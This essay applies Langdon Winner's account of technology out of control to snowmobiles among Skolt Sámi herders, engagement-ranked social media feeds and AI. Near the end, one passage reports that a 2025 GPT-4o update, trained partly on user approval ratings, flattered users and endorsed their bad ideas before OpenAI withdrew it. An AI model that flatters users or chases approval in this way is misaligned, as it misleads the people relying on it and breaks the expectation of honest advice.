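# Technological drift, reverse adaptation and the technological imperative: Langdon Winner's account of technology out of control, tested on AI

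## What Winner meant by autonomous technology

Autonomous technology is the idea that people have lost control of the technical systems they built, so that those systems no longer serve purposes anyone has chosen. Novelists, poets and philosophers had voiced this fear since the early nineteenth century. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner used the phrase as a general label for every claim that technology has slipped out of human control, and asked what, if anything, was true in each. His work became a standard reference in the social study of science and technology. In 2020 the field's scholarly society gave him its Bernal Prize, jointly with Sharon Traweek, as the philosopher Alfred Nordmann records in a response to Winner's prize lecture.

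Winner came to the subject in the 1960s at the University of California, Berkeley, whose leaders thought of the university as a vast mechanism for research, training and social service. In December 1964 he heard a speaker there urge the crowd to put their bodies on the gears and stop the machine. The machine in that speech was an institution full of people, and institutions remained Winner's central interest.

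Students of politics usually ask who governs. Winner thought this question important but lopsided, because people who ask it look only for powerful persons and groups. He also asked what governs, meaning whether certain conditions and requirements determine how a technological society runs, whoever holds office. Knowing who is in charge doesn't explain much if a new owner or government would have to do much the same as the old one.

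This idea carries an obvious danger. The economist Seymour Melman, who wrote on the management of the American military economy, objected that men may be captives, "but only of other men", and that talk of runaway weapons discourages anyone from doing anything about them. Winner granted that his approach was one-sided and left out much of political life. He also gave the worst example of the idea's abuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, offered runaway technology in his memoirs as a partial excuse for the crimes of the Nazi regime. Winner rejected the excuse but was struck that so many readers had found it intelligible.

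### Apparatus, technique and organization

Part of the confusion lay in the word "technology". Webster's dictionary of 1909 gave it the modest sense of systematic knowledge of the industrial arts. The 1961 edition stretched it to all the means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture, and everyday speech had already gone further. Winner did not try to legislate usage. He sorted what people call technology under three headings:

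- Apparatus means physical devices, such as tools, machines, instruments and weapons.
- Technique means the skills, methods and routines that people follow, step by step, for a purpose.
- Organization means technical arrangements of people, such as factories, armies, bureaucracies and research teams.

Winner also used the word "network" for large systems that join people and apparatus over great distances. A railway has locomotives and track, timetables and signalling rules, and a company with its staff. Someone who complains that the railway no longer serves the public may mean any of these parts, or how they fit together. This makes the claim that a technology resists direction much less mysterious. The claim doesn't require machines to have a will of their own, because the technology includes people, who have jobs, habits and rules to follow.

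### A loss of steering

"Autonomy" is a term from politics and ethics. An autonomous being governs itself; for the philosopher Immanuel Kant, autonomy was the will's capacity to follow moral laws that it gives itself. Winner admitted that the word looks bizarre when applied to machines. He used it mostly to mean a lack of outside control. One would expect human will to govern technology, and technology is autonomous to the extent that human will fails to do so.

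He described the failure in terms of three common-sense beliefs. These are that people know best what they have made, that they have it under firm control, and that tools are neutral, so any good or harm comes from the user. He thought modern conditions had weakened all three. Specialists understand little beyond their own fragment of a system. Freeways, weapons systems and power networks keep expanding in a way that makes it hard to believe in their "controlled use". Technical means also favor some ends and crowd out others, and he doubted that anyone would call the machinery of the industrial age neutral toward the ideals of medieval society. He called technologies of this sort "tools without handles".

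Nobody, Winner insisted, has argued that technology is completely separate from human motives. People are present at every step, wanting things, deciding and acting. In his image, there is someone at the wheel and the car does not literally drive itself. His concern was the relation between driver and car, which often differs from what the ordinary idea of using a tool would lead us to expect. On that idea, a person starts with an end, picks a means, uses it and judges the result. In a large system, hardly anyone takes part in the whole sequence. Consumers meet only the finished product, and most employees see only the stage at which they work.

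### Choices and adaptive responses

In its strong form, technological determinism holds that a society's technical base is the fundamental condition of all its social life, and that changes in technology are the most important source of social change. Winner thought neither claim could be proved, because nobody can isolate one cause from others such as climate, population, religion and markets. Society also influences technology, as Japanese tools reflect Japanese traditions. His later essay *Do Artifacts have Politics?* finds "an obvious wisdom" in the opposite maxim, that what matters is the social or economic system around a technology, as a corrective to naive determinism.

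But he was also dissatisfied with the view that societies simply choose their technologies. He noticed that scholars of modernization tended to hold both positions at once. The political scientist David Apter, for example, described modernization as a process within which governments must act, but also defined being modern as seeing life in terms of alternatives and choices. Winner wanted to know at which points in such a process anyone makes a real choice.

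Winner's best case is a small community, the Skolt Lapps (now usually called the Skolt Sámi), reindeer herders in the Sevettijärvi region of Finland whom the anthropologist Pertti Pelto studied. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought in a snowmobile for fishing trips, and the herders soon replaced their skis and dogsleds with snowmobiles. They wanted faster herding and got it, since the annual roundup now took a single operation. They therefore gave up the winter herding that had kept people and animals in close contact. The tame reindeer went wild, and after that only an organized party of snowmobiles could corral them. The herds shrank, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. The machines and their upkeep cost cash, and many families had to sell their animals and leave herding. Some became wage laborers. People came to need telephones, washing machines and chain saws, and a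 community of rough equals very quickly divided into ranks.

The Skolts chose the snowmobile but not the changes that followed. A family that still preferred skis, for example, could no longer gather its herd on them. Winner drew from this case a distinction between a true choice and an adaptive response to conditions created by a new order. A choice involves deliberation about an outcome. In an adaptive response, a person makes the best of circumstances that have already changed, often sensibly, and in doing so changes them a little more for everyone else.

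One community cannot establish a general law, and Pelto himself stopped short of determinism, since differences between individuals affected who prospered. A defender of free choice could also answer that the Skolts did choose, though in ignorance. Winner allowed that some kind of choice is always possible, but asked whether that was enough. A harder objection, which he half concedes, is that often a few people choose and everyone else adapts. Aristotle Onassis decided to build a fleet of supertankers, and nobody consulted the people whose beaches the oil reached. In such a case, "who governs?" still has a good answer, at least for the first step. Winner's point holds better for what comes after, when many people's adaptations add up to a result that even the powerful did not plan.

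His word for this condition was "somnambulism (rather than determinism)". A sleepwalker can wake up.

### Technological dynamism

Winner argued that each case of technology "out of control" combines an actual process in the world with people's tendency to let it run with little intervention. Together they produce what he called technological dynamism, a movement in history that continues largely without conscious human guidance. He invited readers to send him lists of technological changes that were truly voluntary, and said he would gladly agree with them. He claimed only that important kinds of change are not truly voluntary.

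J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs, supplied Winner with a striking instance of the disposition. At a security hearing in 1954 he recalled his doubts about developing the hydrogen bomb. The program of 1949 was so tortured, he said, that one could well argue against it. The program of 1951 was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". Once he saw how to make the thing, making it seemed settled, and only its use remained open for discussion. (Rivalry with the Soviet Union surely mattered as well, and Winner says nothing of it at this point.)

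The formula sets a useful standard of proof. To show dynamism, one must find that those in a position to intervene mostly did not, and that something other than satisfaction with the results explains why. Rapid and far-reaching change is not enough, because people may have wanted the change and steered it. The formula also implies that the process need not continue if the disposition changes.

Winner assembled much of this from earlier writers. He took from Karl Marx the idea that each generation inherits its productive equipment without choosing it, and that working arrangements take shape without the knowledge of the people in them. Marx, however, always held that the capitalist class controlled the machines. In *The Technological Society*, the French sociologist Jacques Ellul argued instead that technique, by which he meant all rational and efficient methods, grows by its own logic, so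 that any elite in charge would have to follow the same course. Winner called Ellul's book his starting point, but he rejected its claims that science and technique are the same and that invention is a steady accumulation. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith gave him a more concrete model, the large corporation. Advanced production ties up capital and specialists for years, so the firm has to plan, and it protects its plans by managing the wants of the customers it supposedly serves.

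### Three mechanisms

Winner's account relies mainly on three mechanisms. Technological drift occurs when the effects of many innovations accumulate without anyone choosing or stopping them. Reverse adaptation occurs when people adjust their ends to match the character of the available means. The technological imperative is the need to supply everything a technology requires to work once people have chosen it.

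Winner uses the car to discuss each of these mechanisms, and although he never connects them himself, the example shows how one can lead to another. People buy cars in order to travel. Under the technological imperative, a society of drivers must also provide the factories, repair shops, fuel and highways that cars need. Good roads allow families to live farther from their jobs and shops. Through drift, separate decisions to buy, build and move add up over decades to congestion, dirty air and sprawling suburbs. By then many errands require a car, and the wish to get around has narrowed into a wish to own one, as reverse adaptation would lead us to expect. More cars then bring calls for more roads.

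This sequence is not inevitable. A city can keep its trams or reject a motorway. Winner sympathised with campaigners against ill-considered urban highways, but he doubted that fighting one road at a time would address the causes that such problems share.

The old dispute now extends to artificial intelligence. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) uses AI to examine why some early warnings about a technology lead to action while others do not. It quotes Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen's remark that although technology may not drive history, influential people believe that it does, and that their belief has real consequences. This remark bears directly on Winner's "disposition".

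Generative AI is software that produces text, images, computer code or other material on request, using patterns it has learned from very large collections of examples. Data centers are buildings full of computers, with their own power supply and cooling, where companies train AI models and run them for users elsewhere. Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable current models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In Winner's vocabulary, the data center is apparatus, the procedure for training a model is technique, and the developer is an organization. A chatbot with millions of users depends on all three, and on chip factories, power lines and the working habits of the people who have come to rely on it.

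## Technological drift: how unchosen effects accumulate

Winner thought that what people often call determinism is better named "technological drift", his term for effects that accumulate without anyone choosing or stopping them. The economist Robert Heilbroner had argued that technological determinism is a problem of a particular period, in which technical change has been unleashed but the agencies that might guide it are still rudimentary. Winner thought this condition hardly deserved the word "determinism", because it follows no law and moves toward no fixed conclusion. Innovation proceeds in many different directions, and nobody knows where it will end.

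Technological drift starts when people develop each technology for a limited purpose and judge it by little more than whether it serves that purpose. Once in use, the technologies affect one another in more ways than any person or institution can anticipate. Except in cases of extreme danger or disaster, hardly anyone has the means to regulate the combined result. People still control their own tools, but that control does little to solve problems caused by the combination.

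The people harmed by the result then organize too late. In the pluralist theory of American politics, people notice what affects their interests, form groups and bargain with other groups. Winner pointed out that people cannot form a group around an effect they haven't noticed, and that by the time they notice it, it may be irreversible. They can then ask only for compensation or a fairer share of the benefits. He called this style of politics "barndoor closure", after shutting the barn door once the horses have gone. His examples were pollution and the loss of privacy to information technology.

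Harvey Brooks, Herbert Simon and other students of technology had argued in a report that the problem arose because no institution had the job of making the strongest case against a technical trend. They wanted government agencies to involve more groups in assessing technologies early. Winner doubted that more research and more interest groups would be enough. He thought the reformers had not thought carefully enough about what they meant by "unintended consequences".

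### Kinds of unintended effect

Some of these consequences are physical and simple. When a factory dumps mercury into a brook and wildlife dies downstream, an investigator can trace the harm back to the factory. Other physical effects are cumulative. Detergents, waste heat and asbestos fibers come from many sources over many years, so the harm is harder to observe and to attribute to anyone.

Winner was more interested in effects that depend on people's choices. A new device opens up possibilities, and people decide what to do with them. Pascal, Leibniz and Babbage had no inkling of the later uses of their calculating machines. Philo Farnsworth had only a limited sense of what his television tube would mean for society, and he could not have predicted the rest even with a complete knowledge of the tube. Winner argued that the language of cause and effect is inadequate in such cases, because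 the people involved have intentions and bear some responsibility for what they do.

He also separated effects that nobody could have foreseen from those that people could have foreseen but did not prevent. He put many familiar ills in the second group. City governments, for example, could have anticipated the rising noise of traffic and machinery and limited it before it endangered health. If all the effects of drift were unforeseeable, people could only innovate less or put up with the results. But ignorance cannot fully explain the effects if many of them were foreseeable.

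The American sociologist Robert K. Merton had already listed some other explanations in 1936, in *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*. Besides ignorance, he named error, such as assuming that what worked before will work again. People may also want an immediate result so much that they don't consider any others, which seems to be the case with city noise. Or they may hold values that require an action regardless of its consequences. A public prediction can also change behavior and so defeat itself. But Merton dealt mainly with isolated acts and asked why the person acting fails to foresee the consequences. Winner's subject was the combined effect of many acts by different people, each of whom may have judged their own part correctly.

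### The Skolt herders and the snowmobile

The reindeer herders of Sevettijärvi, who had chosen the snowmobile but not what came after it, are Winner's fullest example. They bought their first two machines for herding in the winter of 1962–63. Three more followed the next winter, then five, eight and sixteen, and by 1971 almost every one of the 72 households had at least one. Rogers (1983), in *Diffusion of Innovations*, took these figures from Pelto's fieldwork. The machines cut the round trip to the Norwegian stores from three days by sled to five hours. (Reindeer pulled the Skolts' sleds; Winner's "dogsleds" are a slip.)

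The herders chose under different conditions. Müller-Wille and Pelto (1971) reported in *Technological change and its impact in Arctic regions* that the earliest buyers in neighboring Kaldoaivi, where herders used snowmobiles first, were wealthy, young and influential. A snowmobile cost between $1,000 and $1,400 in 1969. It gave its owner such an advantage that other herders had to buy one too, at a severe cost, or drop out. The last man in the area to travel by reindeer sled was seventy years old, and he eventually bought a snowmobile too. Helander-Renvall's *Logical Adaptation to Modern Technology* describes enormous social pressure on those who resisted.

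This story includes all of Winner's kinds of effect. The reindeer's fright at the noise and smell of the machines was a simple physical effect, and the apparent fall in births after repeated chases was a cumulative one. Other losses came from the herders' own decisions. Families slaughtered reindeer to pay for the machine and for fuel and repairs, which cost about $425 a year. This shrank the herds that had to support the expense.

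Within a decade the average herd in Sevettijärvi fell from 52 reindeer to 12. About two-thirds of the households gave up herding, and most of their members could not find other work. By 1971, one family that had bought a snowmobile fairly early owned a third of the community's reindeer. The anthropologist Tim Ingold, who lived there in the early 1970s, found that owners had so little contact with their animals that they had to hunt them. *A Changing Culture*, Whitaker's review of Ingold's book, reports that he called this "predatory pastoralism". Owners also had trouble marking their calves, and many unmarked calves passed into the herding association's common stock.

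The machines also brought gains. Herders spent more time with their families, and Sámi from different areas met more often and began to feel more solidarity. In Kaldoaivi, herders who had once managed one or two main roundups a season held six in 1968–69 and sold 1,750 animals. But Müller-Wille and Pelto judged that any economic gains had gone to the rather small group who could afford the machines.

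Nobody chose this outcome. According to Rogers, Pelto explained that at no point in the snowmobile's spread could the Skolts have met to study its likely effects and decide whether it should go ahead. They lacked the technical knowledge to foresee those effects, their society was very individualistic, and the first buyers gained too much for anyone to hold the rest back.

The snowmobile does not account for all of this. The winter of 1967–68 was exceptionally harsh, and several hundred reindeer starved in Kaldoaivi that spring. The later concentration of herds was not simply drift either. Itkonen (2018), in *Changing Work Patterns of the Skolt Sámi*, found that the share of Sevettijärvi's Skolts who made part of their living from reindeer fell from 100 percent in 1951 to 25 percent in 2002. But he also found that the Finnish state, after joining the European Union in 1995, deliberately steered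 subsidies to owners of at least 80 reindeer. Shortly after the policy began, 85 percent of the local herders objected to it. Because they noticed the change in time to object but still lost, this is an ordinary case of "who governs?"

The snowmobile had much smaller effects elsewhere. Stammler (2009), in *Mobile Phone Revolution in the Tundra?*, argued that it brought no comparable revolution to the Russian tundra, where distances were long, fuel and spare parts were hard to get, and Soviet planners had other priorities for transport. He thought it was an overstatement to credit mechanized transport alone with the changes in the north. Nakada (2021), who compared reindeer sleds and snowmobiles among herders in the Russian republic of Sakha, also noted that snowmobiles had not brought such drastic change everywhere. These comparisons count against any claim that the snowmobile had to transform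 herding. They are compatible with drift, because in Winner's account a technology's effects come from how it combines with its surroundings.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the best-known account of the problem of timing. Early in the life of a technology, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the effects of a technology become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic life. The same process makes the technology hard to remove.

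The Skolts fit the pattern well. In the first winter they could easily have given up two snowmobiles, but nobody had any evidence of shrinking herds. Ten years later the evidence was plain, but they could no longer go back to draft reindeer. Herders in Kaldoaivi had sold theirs to other parts of Lapland, mostly for racing.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions they could reverse, instead of trying to forecast better. They could do this by keeping several technical options open, building in small units, and avoiding large fixed costs that they would lose if the decision proved wrong. He also warned against what he called the hedging circle. Energy planners, for example, fear a shortage and build generously for the growth they expect. Consumers adjust to the plentiful supply, and demand then grows much as the planners had assumed.

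Genus and Stirling object that Collingridge never said how to identify the people a technology will affect, or how to give them influence over it. The snowmobile suggests a further difficulty, which is that a technology can become entrenched even when adopting it looked reversible. Snowmobiles were small, and a household could buy or sell one without special infrastructure. But they became entrenched because the draft animals and the old contact with the herds disappeared as their use spread. To keep the option of going back, someone would have had to keep paying for sleds and trained reindeer that almost nobody wanted.

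Collingridge's dilemma explains how even conscientious people can end up with harms they would have prevented if they had known of them, but it doesn't explain harms people could have expected, such as city noise. To explain those, Winner looked to modern societies' attitudes toward innovation.

### A voluntary determinism

Winner wrote that unintended consequences are "not not intended", meaning that people do not aim for them but usually do not set out to prevent them either. A town that builds a road does not aim to create noise, but its plan seldom includes anything to prevent it.

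Winner then made the stronger claim that Western societies have known for two centuries that technology always does more than anyone intends, and that they count on it. People who back an innovation expect benefits they can't yet name, and they accept that unnamed harms will come too. He asked readers to imagine a world in which every technology did exactly what its makers specified and nothing more. It would be much poorer than ours. A society that wants the unplanned benefits therefore has a reason not to insist on knowing the results in advance, and Winner thought this was why people had come to regard utopian planners as fools.

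This is what Winner meant by calling drift a "voluntary determinism". People consent to the general practice of releasing innovations and finding out their effects later, but they don't choose the particular changes, which arrive as if from outside. His example was television, which had influenced children for almost thirty years before social scientists treated its effects on them as a serious question. He noted that even critics of the time felt obliged to profess loyalty to technology. A National Academy of Sciences report on assessing technology said repeatedly that it was not meant to restrain it.

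The weaker claim seems right and useful, because failing to prevent something may be a fault even in people who didn't want it to happen. The stronger claim needs more evidence than Winner gave, because it attributes a tacit bargain to whole societies. Investors and ministries of industry may well strike such a bargain, and the disclaimers in the Academy's report suggest that the taboo he described was real. But nothing suggests that the Skolts saw unknown benefits as a fair exchange for the loss of their herds. Many of them bought a snowmobile because they would otherwise have had to stop herding. Calling drift voluntary on the basis of such consent leaves the word with little meaning and hides the difference between the people who took the risk and the people who bore the losses.

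### Is drift special to technology?

Winner himself raised the most obvious objection: all action has consequences that nobody foresees, so "technological drift" is merely a modern name for the human condition. The Athenian statesman Solon warned in a poem that every deed carries danger and that nobody can tell how a thing will end once it has begun. The political theorist Hannah Arendt explained that this is because people act among others who react, and each reaction starts something new.

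In Winner's view, philosophers may be right that some consequences will always escape us, but many of the ills blamed on technology could have been foreseen and controlled. He added that technology increases the power and range of human action, and that modern societies treat proposals to restrain it as close to heresy.

These replies show that drift may be faster and more far-reaching under modern conditions, and that people resist it less than they could. They don't show that technological drift differs in kind from drift in other social changes. A new tax or a mass migration can also have unchosen effects that accumulate. Winner's broad definition of technology weakens the contrast further because it includes methods and organizations as well as machines, and so covers a tax office. It seems best to treat drift as a common feature of social change that is often pronounced where technologies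 spread quickly. That is a smaller claim, but it leaves Winner's political point about late organization intact.

Another objection is that many side effects are good. Merton had warned against equating unforeseen consequences with undesirable ones, and Winner agreed that beneficial surprises occur. He set them aside on the grounds that everyone understands they "take care of themselves". This is reasonable for someone looking for problems to solve, but not for someone judging whether drift is bad overall, because counting only the harms will always make drift look harmful. The omission is more awkward given Winner's own claim that people tolerate drift because they expect to gain from it.

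The complaint that survives is about distribution. Benefits and harms often fall on different people, and Rogers concluded from a large body of research that innovations usually widen the gap between early and late adopters. He also found that this was not inevitable. In Kenya, Röling and colleagues selected 308 farmers who still had not adopted hybrid seed corn about nine years after it reached their community, and gave them training and access to credit. Ninety percent then adopted it, and within two years the average trainee had passed it on to three others. The organizers changed who could use the new corn without having to foresee all its effects.

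## Recommender systems built for engagement: a test of drift

A social media feed is a harder case for drift than the snowmobile. The Skolt households bought their machines one at a time, and nobody was in charge of the combined result. A feed has an owner that employs the programmers and can change the software for every user within days. If the harms of feeds still accumulated without anyone choosing or stopping them, drift can happen inside a single company. If the owner wanted the result, or was content with it, the old question of who governs is more useful than drift for explaining those harms.

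A recommender system is the software that chooses and orders what each user sees in a feed. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X (Twitter until July 2023) all depend on one. These systems rely heavily on engagement, meaning the clicks, viewing time, replies and other reactions that a company can record.

### How a feed ranks posts

The system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. For each post, a model trained on past behavior estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, share it or keep watching. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

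score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

X described its feed in these terms in May 2026. A model based on Grok, X's own AI system, predicts the probabilities, and the final score is a weighted combination of them.

The weights can be very uneven. When Twitter published parts of its code in 2023, Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found a note that listed its weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, explains that a reply counted the same as 27 retweets, and a reply that the author answered counted the same as 75. So a 1 percent chance of a reply raised a post's score as much as a 27 percent chance of a retweet. People reply to posts they detest as well as posts they enjoy, and a count of replies does not separate the two.

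An invented example shows what a weight can do. Suppose a company also asks users how much they value what they see, and puts engagement and value on the same scale from 0 to 1. Post A, an insult aimed at a political party, has an engagement score of 0.30 and a value score of 0.20. Post B, some useful advice from a friend, has 0.20 and 0.60. The company gives engagement the weight w and value the weight 1 − w:

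- Post A scores 0.30w + 0.20(1 − w), which equals 0.20 + 0.10w.
- Post B scores 0.20w + 0.60(1 − w), which equals 0.60 − 0.40w.

The two tie at 0.28 when w is 0.8, and the insult ranks first only when w is higher. A company that ranks by engagement alone has set w at 1, so the insult ranks first even though nobody wrote code to favor insults. Somebody chose that weight and may still be surprised by what ranks first as a result.

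In practice companies know much less about value than about engagement. Users rarely answer surveys or press a button to say that they don't want a post (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). So w stays high partly because reactions are easy to record. This exposes companies to Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become less reliable once people aim at it.

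### Facebook's change of 2018

For each harm that critics blame on a feed, one can ask whether the company failed to foresee it, foresaw it and left it alone, or pursued it. The first two cases count as drift, and the third is an ordinary use of power. The answer can change over time, as it did at Facebook.

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favor "meaningful social interactions", above all comments and conversations among friends and family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said he expected people to spend less time on the site as a result. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported, based on internal documents, that Facebook had also made the change because it was worried about a fall in comments, likes and reshares during 2017.

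Facebook's researchers then discovered that publishers and political parties were making their posts angrier and more sensational because such posts drew comments. So far this looks like drift. Facebook changed a formula, thousands of other people adapted to it, and the combined result was not among the aims Facebook had announced.

But the researchers recorded their findings, and their colleagues proposed remedies. One was to remove the extra weight that the formula gave to posts likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Facebook did this for posts about politics and health. According to the documents, Zuckerberg was unwilling to go further in 2020 if it meant a substantial loss of the interactions that the formula counted. Facebook knew of the harm by then but left part of it unaddressed.

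Facebook answered that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before it existed, and that a ranking change had not caused them. The documents mainly show what the staff believed, so they can't settle that point.

### What the experiments found

Milli and colleagues tested whether engagement ranking shows people angrier posts than they would choose for themselves. In February 2023 they collected, for each of 806 American Twitter users, the ten posts that the ranking would have shown first and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed. The users then judged all the posts in mixed order. The ranked posts expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostility toward political opponents, by 0.24. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores are spread. Researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5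 medium.) Reading the ranked posts also left users feeling slightly worse about their political opponents.

The users did not particularly want this. Overall, they rated the ranked posts only 0.06 standard deviations higher than the recent ones, and they rated the ranked political posts 0.18 lower. Yet Twitter's tests had shown that ranking made people spend more time on the site. This is much like the insult in the example, which gets more engagement even though people value it less.

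Milli and colleagues also re-sorted the posts by what users said they wanted to see. Anger, partisanship and political hostility all fell. But partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because users saw fewer posts from the other political side and fewer attacks on their own. Hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. So some of what critics dislike in feeds is there because users want it.

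Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, asked whether hostile posts change how people feel. They built a browser extension that rearranged X's feed as it loaded, and 1,256 Democrats and Republicans completed the ten-day experiment in the summer of 2024. For the last seven days, the extension moved hostile and antidemocratic posts lower in some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. People who saw fewer of these posts rated the opposing party about 2.1 degrees warmer on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more rated it about 2.5 degrees colder. The researchers compare changes of this size to about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American partisans. The altered feeds also affected anger and sadness while people were reading, but the researchers found no such effect in the survey afterward.

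Neither of these experiments followed people for long, but the largest such experiment lasted three months. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, studied more than 20,000 users of each platform. They gave some users a chronological feed and left the rest with the ranked one. People with the chronological feed used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but their polarization and political attitudes did not detectably change.

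Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a reason why. In 2023 they paid 4,965 American users of X to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. As in the Meta study, people who moved from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not change their views. But among those who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one, views on policy and current events became more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, and the share with a favorable view of Ukraine's president was 7.4 percentage points lower than among those who stayed on the chronological feed. The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, and they kept following such accounts after they switched the ranking off. Neither switch changed polarization.

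Only 1,206 of the participants had started on the chronological feed. They had picked an unusual setting, so they may have been easier to influence than the rest. But if Gauthier and colleagues are right, the Meta study came too late to measure the main effect, because its participants had already spent years with a ranked feed. The herders of Kaldoaivi were in a similar position after selling their draft reindeer.

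Gauthier and colleagues cite earlier research that found the ranking already favored right-wing content in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought X. This makes it more plausible that the conservative shift was unplanned, though it does not rule out the influence of Musk, who endorsed Donald Trump in 2024.

The clearest example of an unforeseen effect comes from a platform that shows its average user about 400 videos a day. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports on a campaign there that changed at most one recommendation in 400. Total use rose by about 2 percent that week, use at night rose by nearly 15 percent, and some of the added engagement lasted for weeks. The recommender system had adapted to people's reactions and extended the change far beyond the campaign itself.

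Some alleged harms may not come from ranking. Milli and colleagues note that studies found viewers often reached extremist YouTube channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. Many people had earlier believed that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to these channels step by step.

### What the companies knew

Unlike experiments on users, lawsuits can show what a company foresaw, because they force the company to hand over documents and its executives to testify. In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. According to the Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026), the jury determined that Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict,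 and both companies have appealed.

The jury's finding that Meta sought to hook users without concern for their well-being covers two classes of effect. Hooking users means pursuing heavy use, so compulsive use is very close to what the jury thought Meta wanted. Depression or lost sleep would be a by-product that Meta tolerated.

A larger case followed in August, when a group of states took Meta to trial in Oakland, California. Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that the states' lawyer told the jury Meta had hidden what it knew and put profits ahead of safety, while Meta called its safety practices best-in-class. Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Meta, testified that the company cared about how often and how long people used its products, even when this harmed their mental well-being. He said the company is "not going to make any money" if people step away from the product.

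The trial ended in a settlement after about a week. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* that Meta had agreed to pay 47 states, limit children's daily time on Instagram and Facebook, stop sending them notifications during school hours, and restrict the display of "like" counts. The payment equals about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue. Because of the settlement, the jury never ruled on the evidence, so Béjar's testimony is still the opinion of one well-informed man.

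The dates fit Winner's picture of people who organize too late. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Meta knew Instagram could harm teenage girls. The states sued in 2023 and settled in 2026. Meta added protections for teenagers in the meantime, though child-safety experts and some former employees dismissed them as cosmetic.

European regulators have gone further and addressed the ranking itself. In February 2026 the European Commission, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. It called for TikTok to change basic design features such as endless scrolling. TikTok called this account "categorically false", as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*. In July the Commission issued similar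 preliminary findings against Facebook and Instagram.

In November the Commission turned to TikTok's recommender system. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, quotes an official who said the case was "addressing a business model". The Commission objects that someone who watches a few videos about sadness or dieting will get many more. Each video may be harmless, and the harm comes from repetition. According to the Commission, TikTok had identified some of these problems in its own risk assessments but had not analyzed them properly or set suitable safeguards. If the Commission is right, TikTok foresaw this harm but did not do enough to prevent it. The findings are not final, and TikTok rejects them as "fundamentally inaccurate".

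Martin also describes an internal TikTok review that Bloomberg had reported on. The company had developed changes to reduce repeated exposure to harmful subjects but withheld them from about 10 percent of its users, who served as a control group. A control group is a sensible way to test a remedy, but the test also shows that TikTok had noticed the problem.

The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly ask for instead of how long they watch. It has also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would forbid platforms from recommending content to children based solely on engagement. The worked example suggests that the word "solely" is a weakness, because a platform could comply by lowering w from 1 to 0.9 and the insult would still come first.

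### A quick reversal at OpenAI

OpenAI corrected a comparable mistake much faster. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed even their bad ideas. Three days later, the company began to withdraw it. OpenAI explained in May that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals it used in training, and that this had weakened another signal that kept flattery in check. Some testers had said the model felt slightly off, but trial users had liked it, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery.

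Training a chatbot on approval is similar to ranking posts by engagement, since both favor what pleases or provokes people in the moment. But OpenAI could trace and undo the effect more easily than platforms could with engagement ranking. The flattery appeared all at once after a single update, and users publicly posted examples of it. OpenAI still had the previous version, and nobody had yet built an audience, a business or a habit around the new one.

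The reversal also cost OpenAI little, and a company that cared only about profit might well have withdrawn a product that people were mocking. The episode therefore doesn't show that good intentions outweigh commercial ones, though it does support Collingridge's view that a technology is easier to correct early on. By the time OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o altogether that August, many users had grown attached to it. They protested, and the company soon brought it back for paying customers.

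### Drift or profit?

Much of this evidence favors profit as an explanation. Winner's account applies only if people failed to intervene for some reason other than satisfaction with the results. Zuckerberg could have intervened in 2020, and the internal documents suggest that he held back to protect the interactions Facebook was counting. A company may sincerely regret a harm and still be satisfied overall with the arrangement that produces it. Calling this drift would give the company's managers the kind of excuse that Melman warned about.

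A defender of Winner could reply that the managers have less choice than they seem to, because a platform that gives up engagement ranking may lose users and advertisers to its rivals. Twitter is a useful test because it changed hands. Musk replaced the management and much else, but the feed still adds up weighted predictions of engagement. No one could have learned much about that part of the formula from knowing who owned the company. This supports asking what governs as well as who. But the pressure on managers is competition for advertising money, so it makes profit a more general explanation and does not replace it. A rule that binds every platform at once could relieve that pressure, and the Commission is attempting this.

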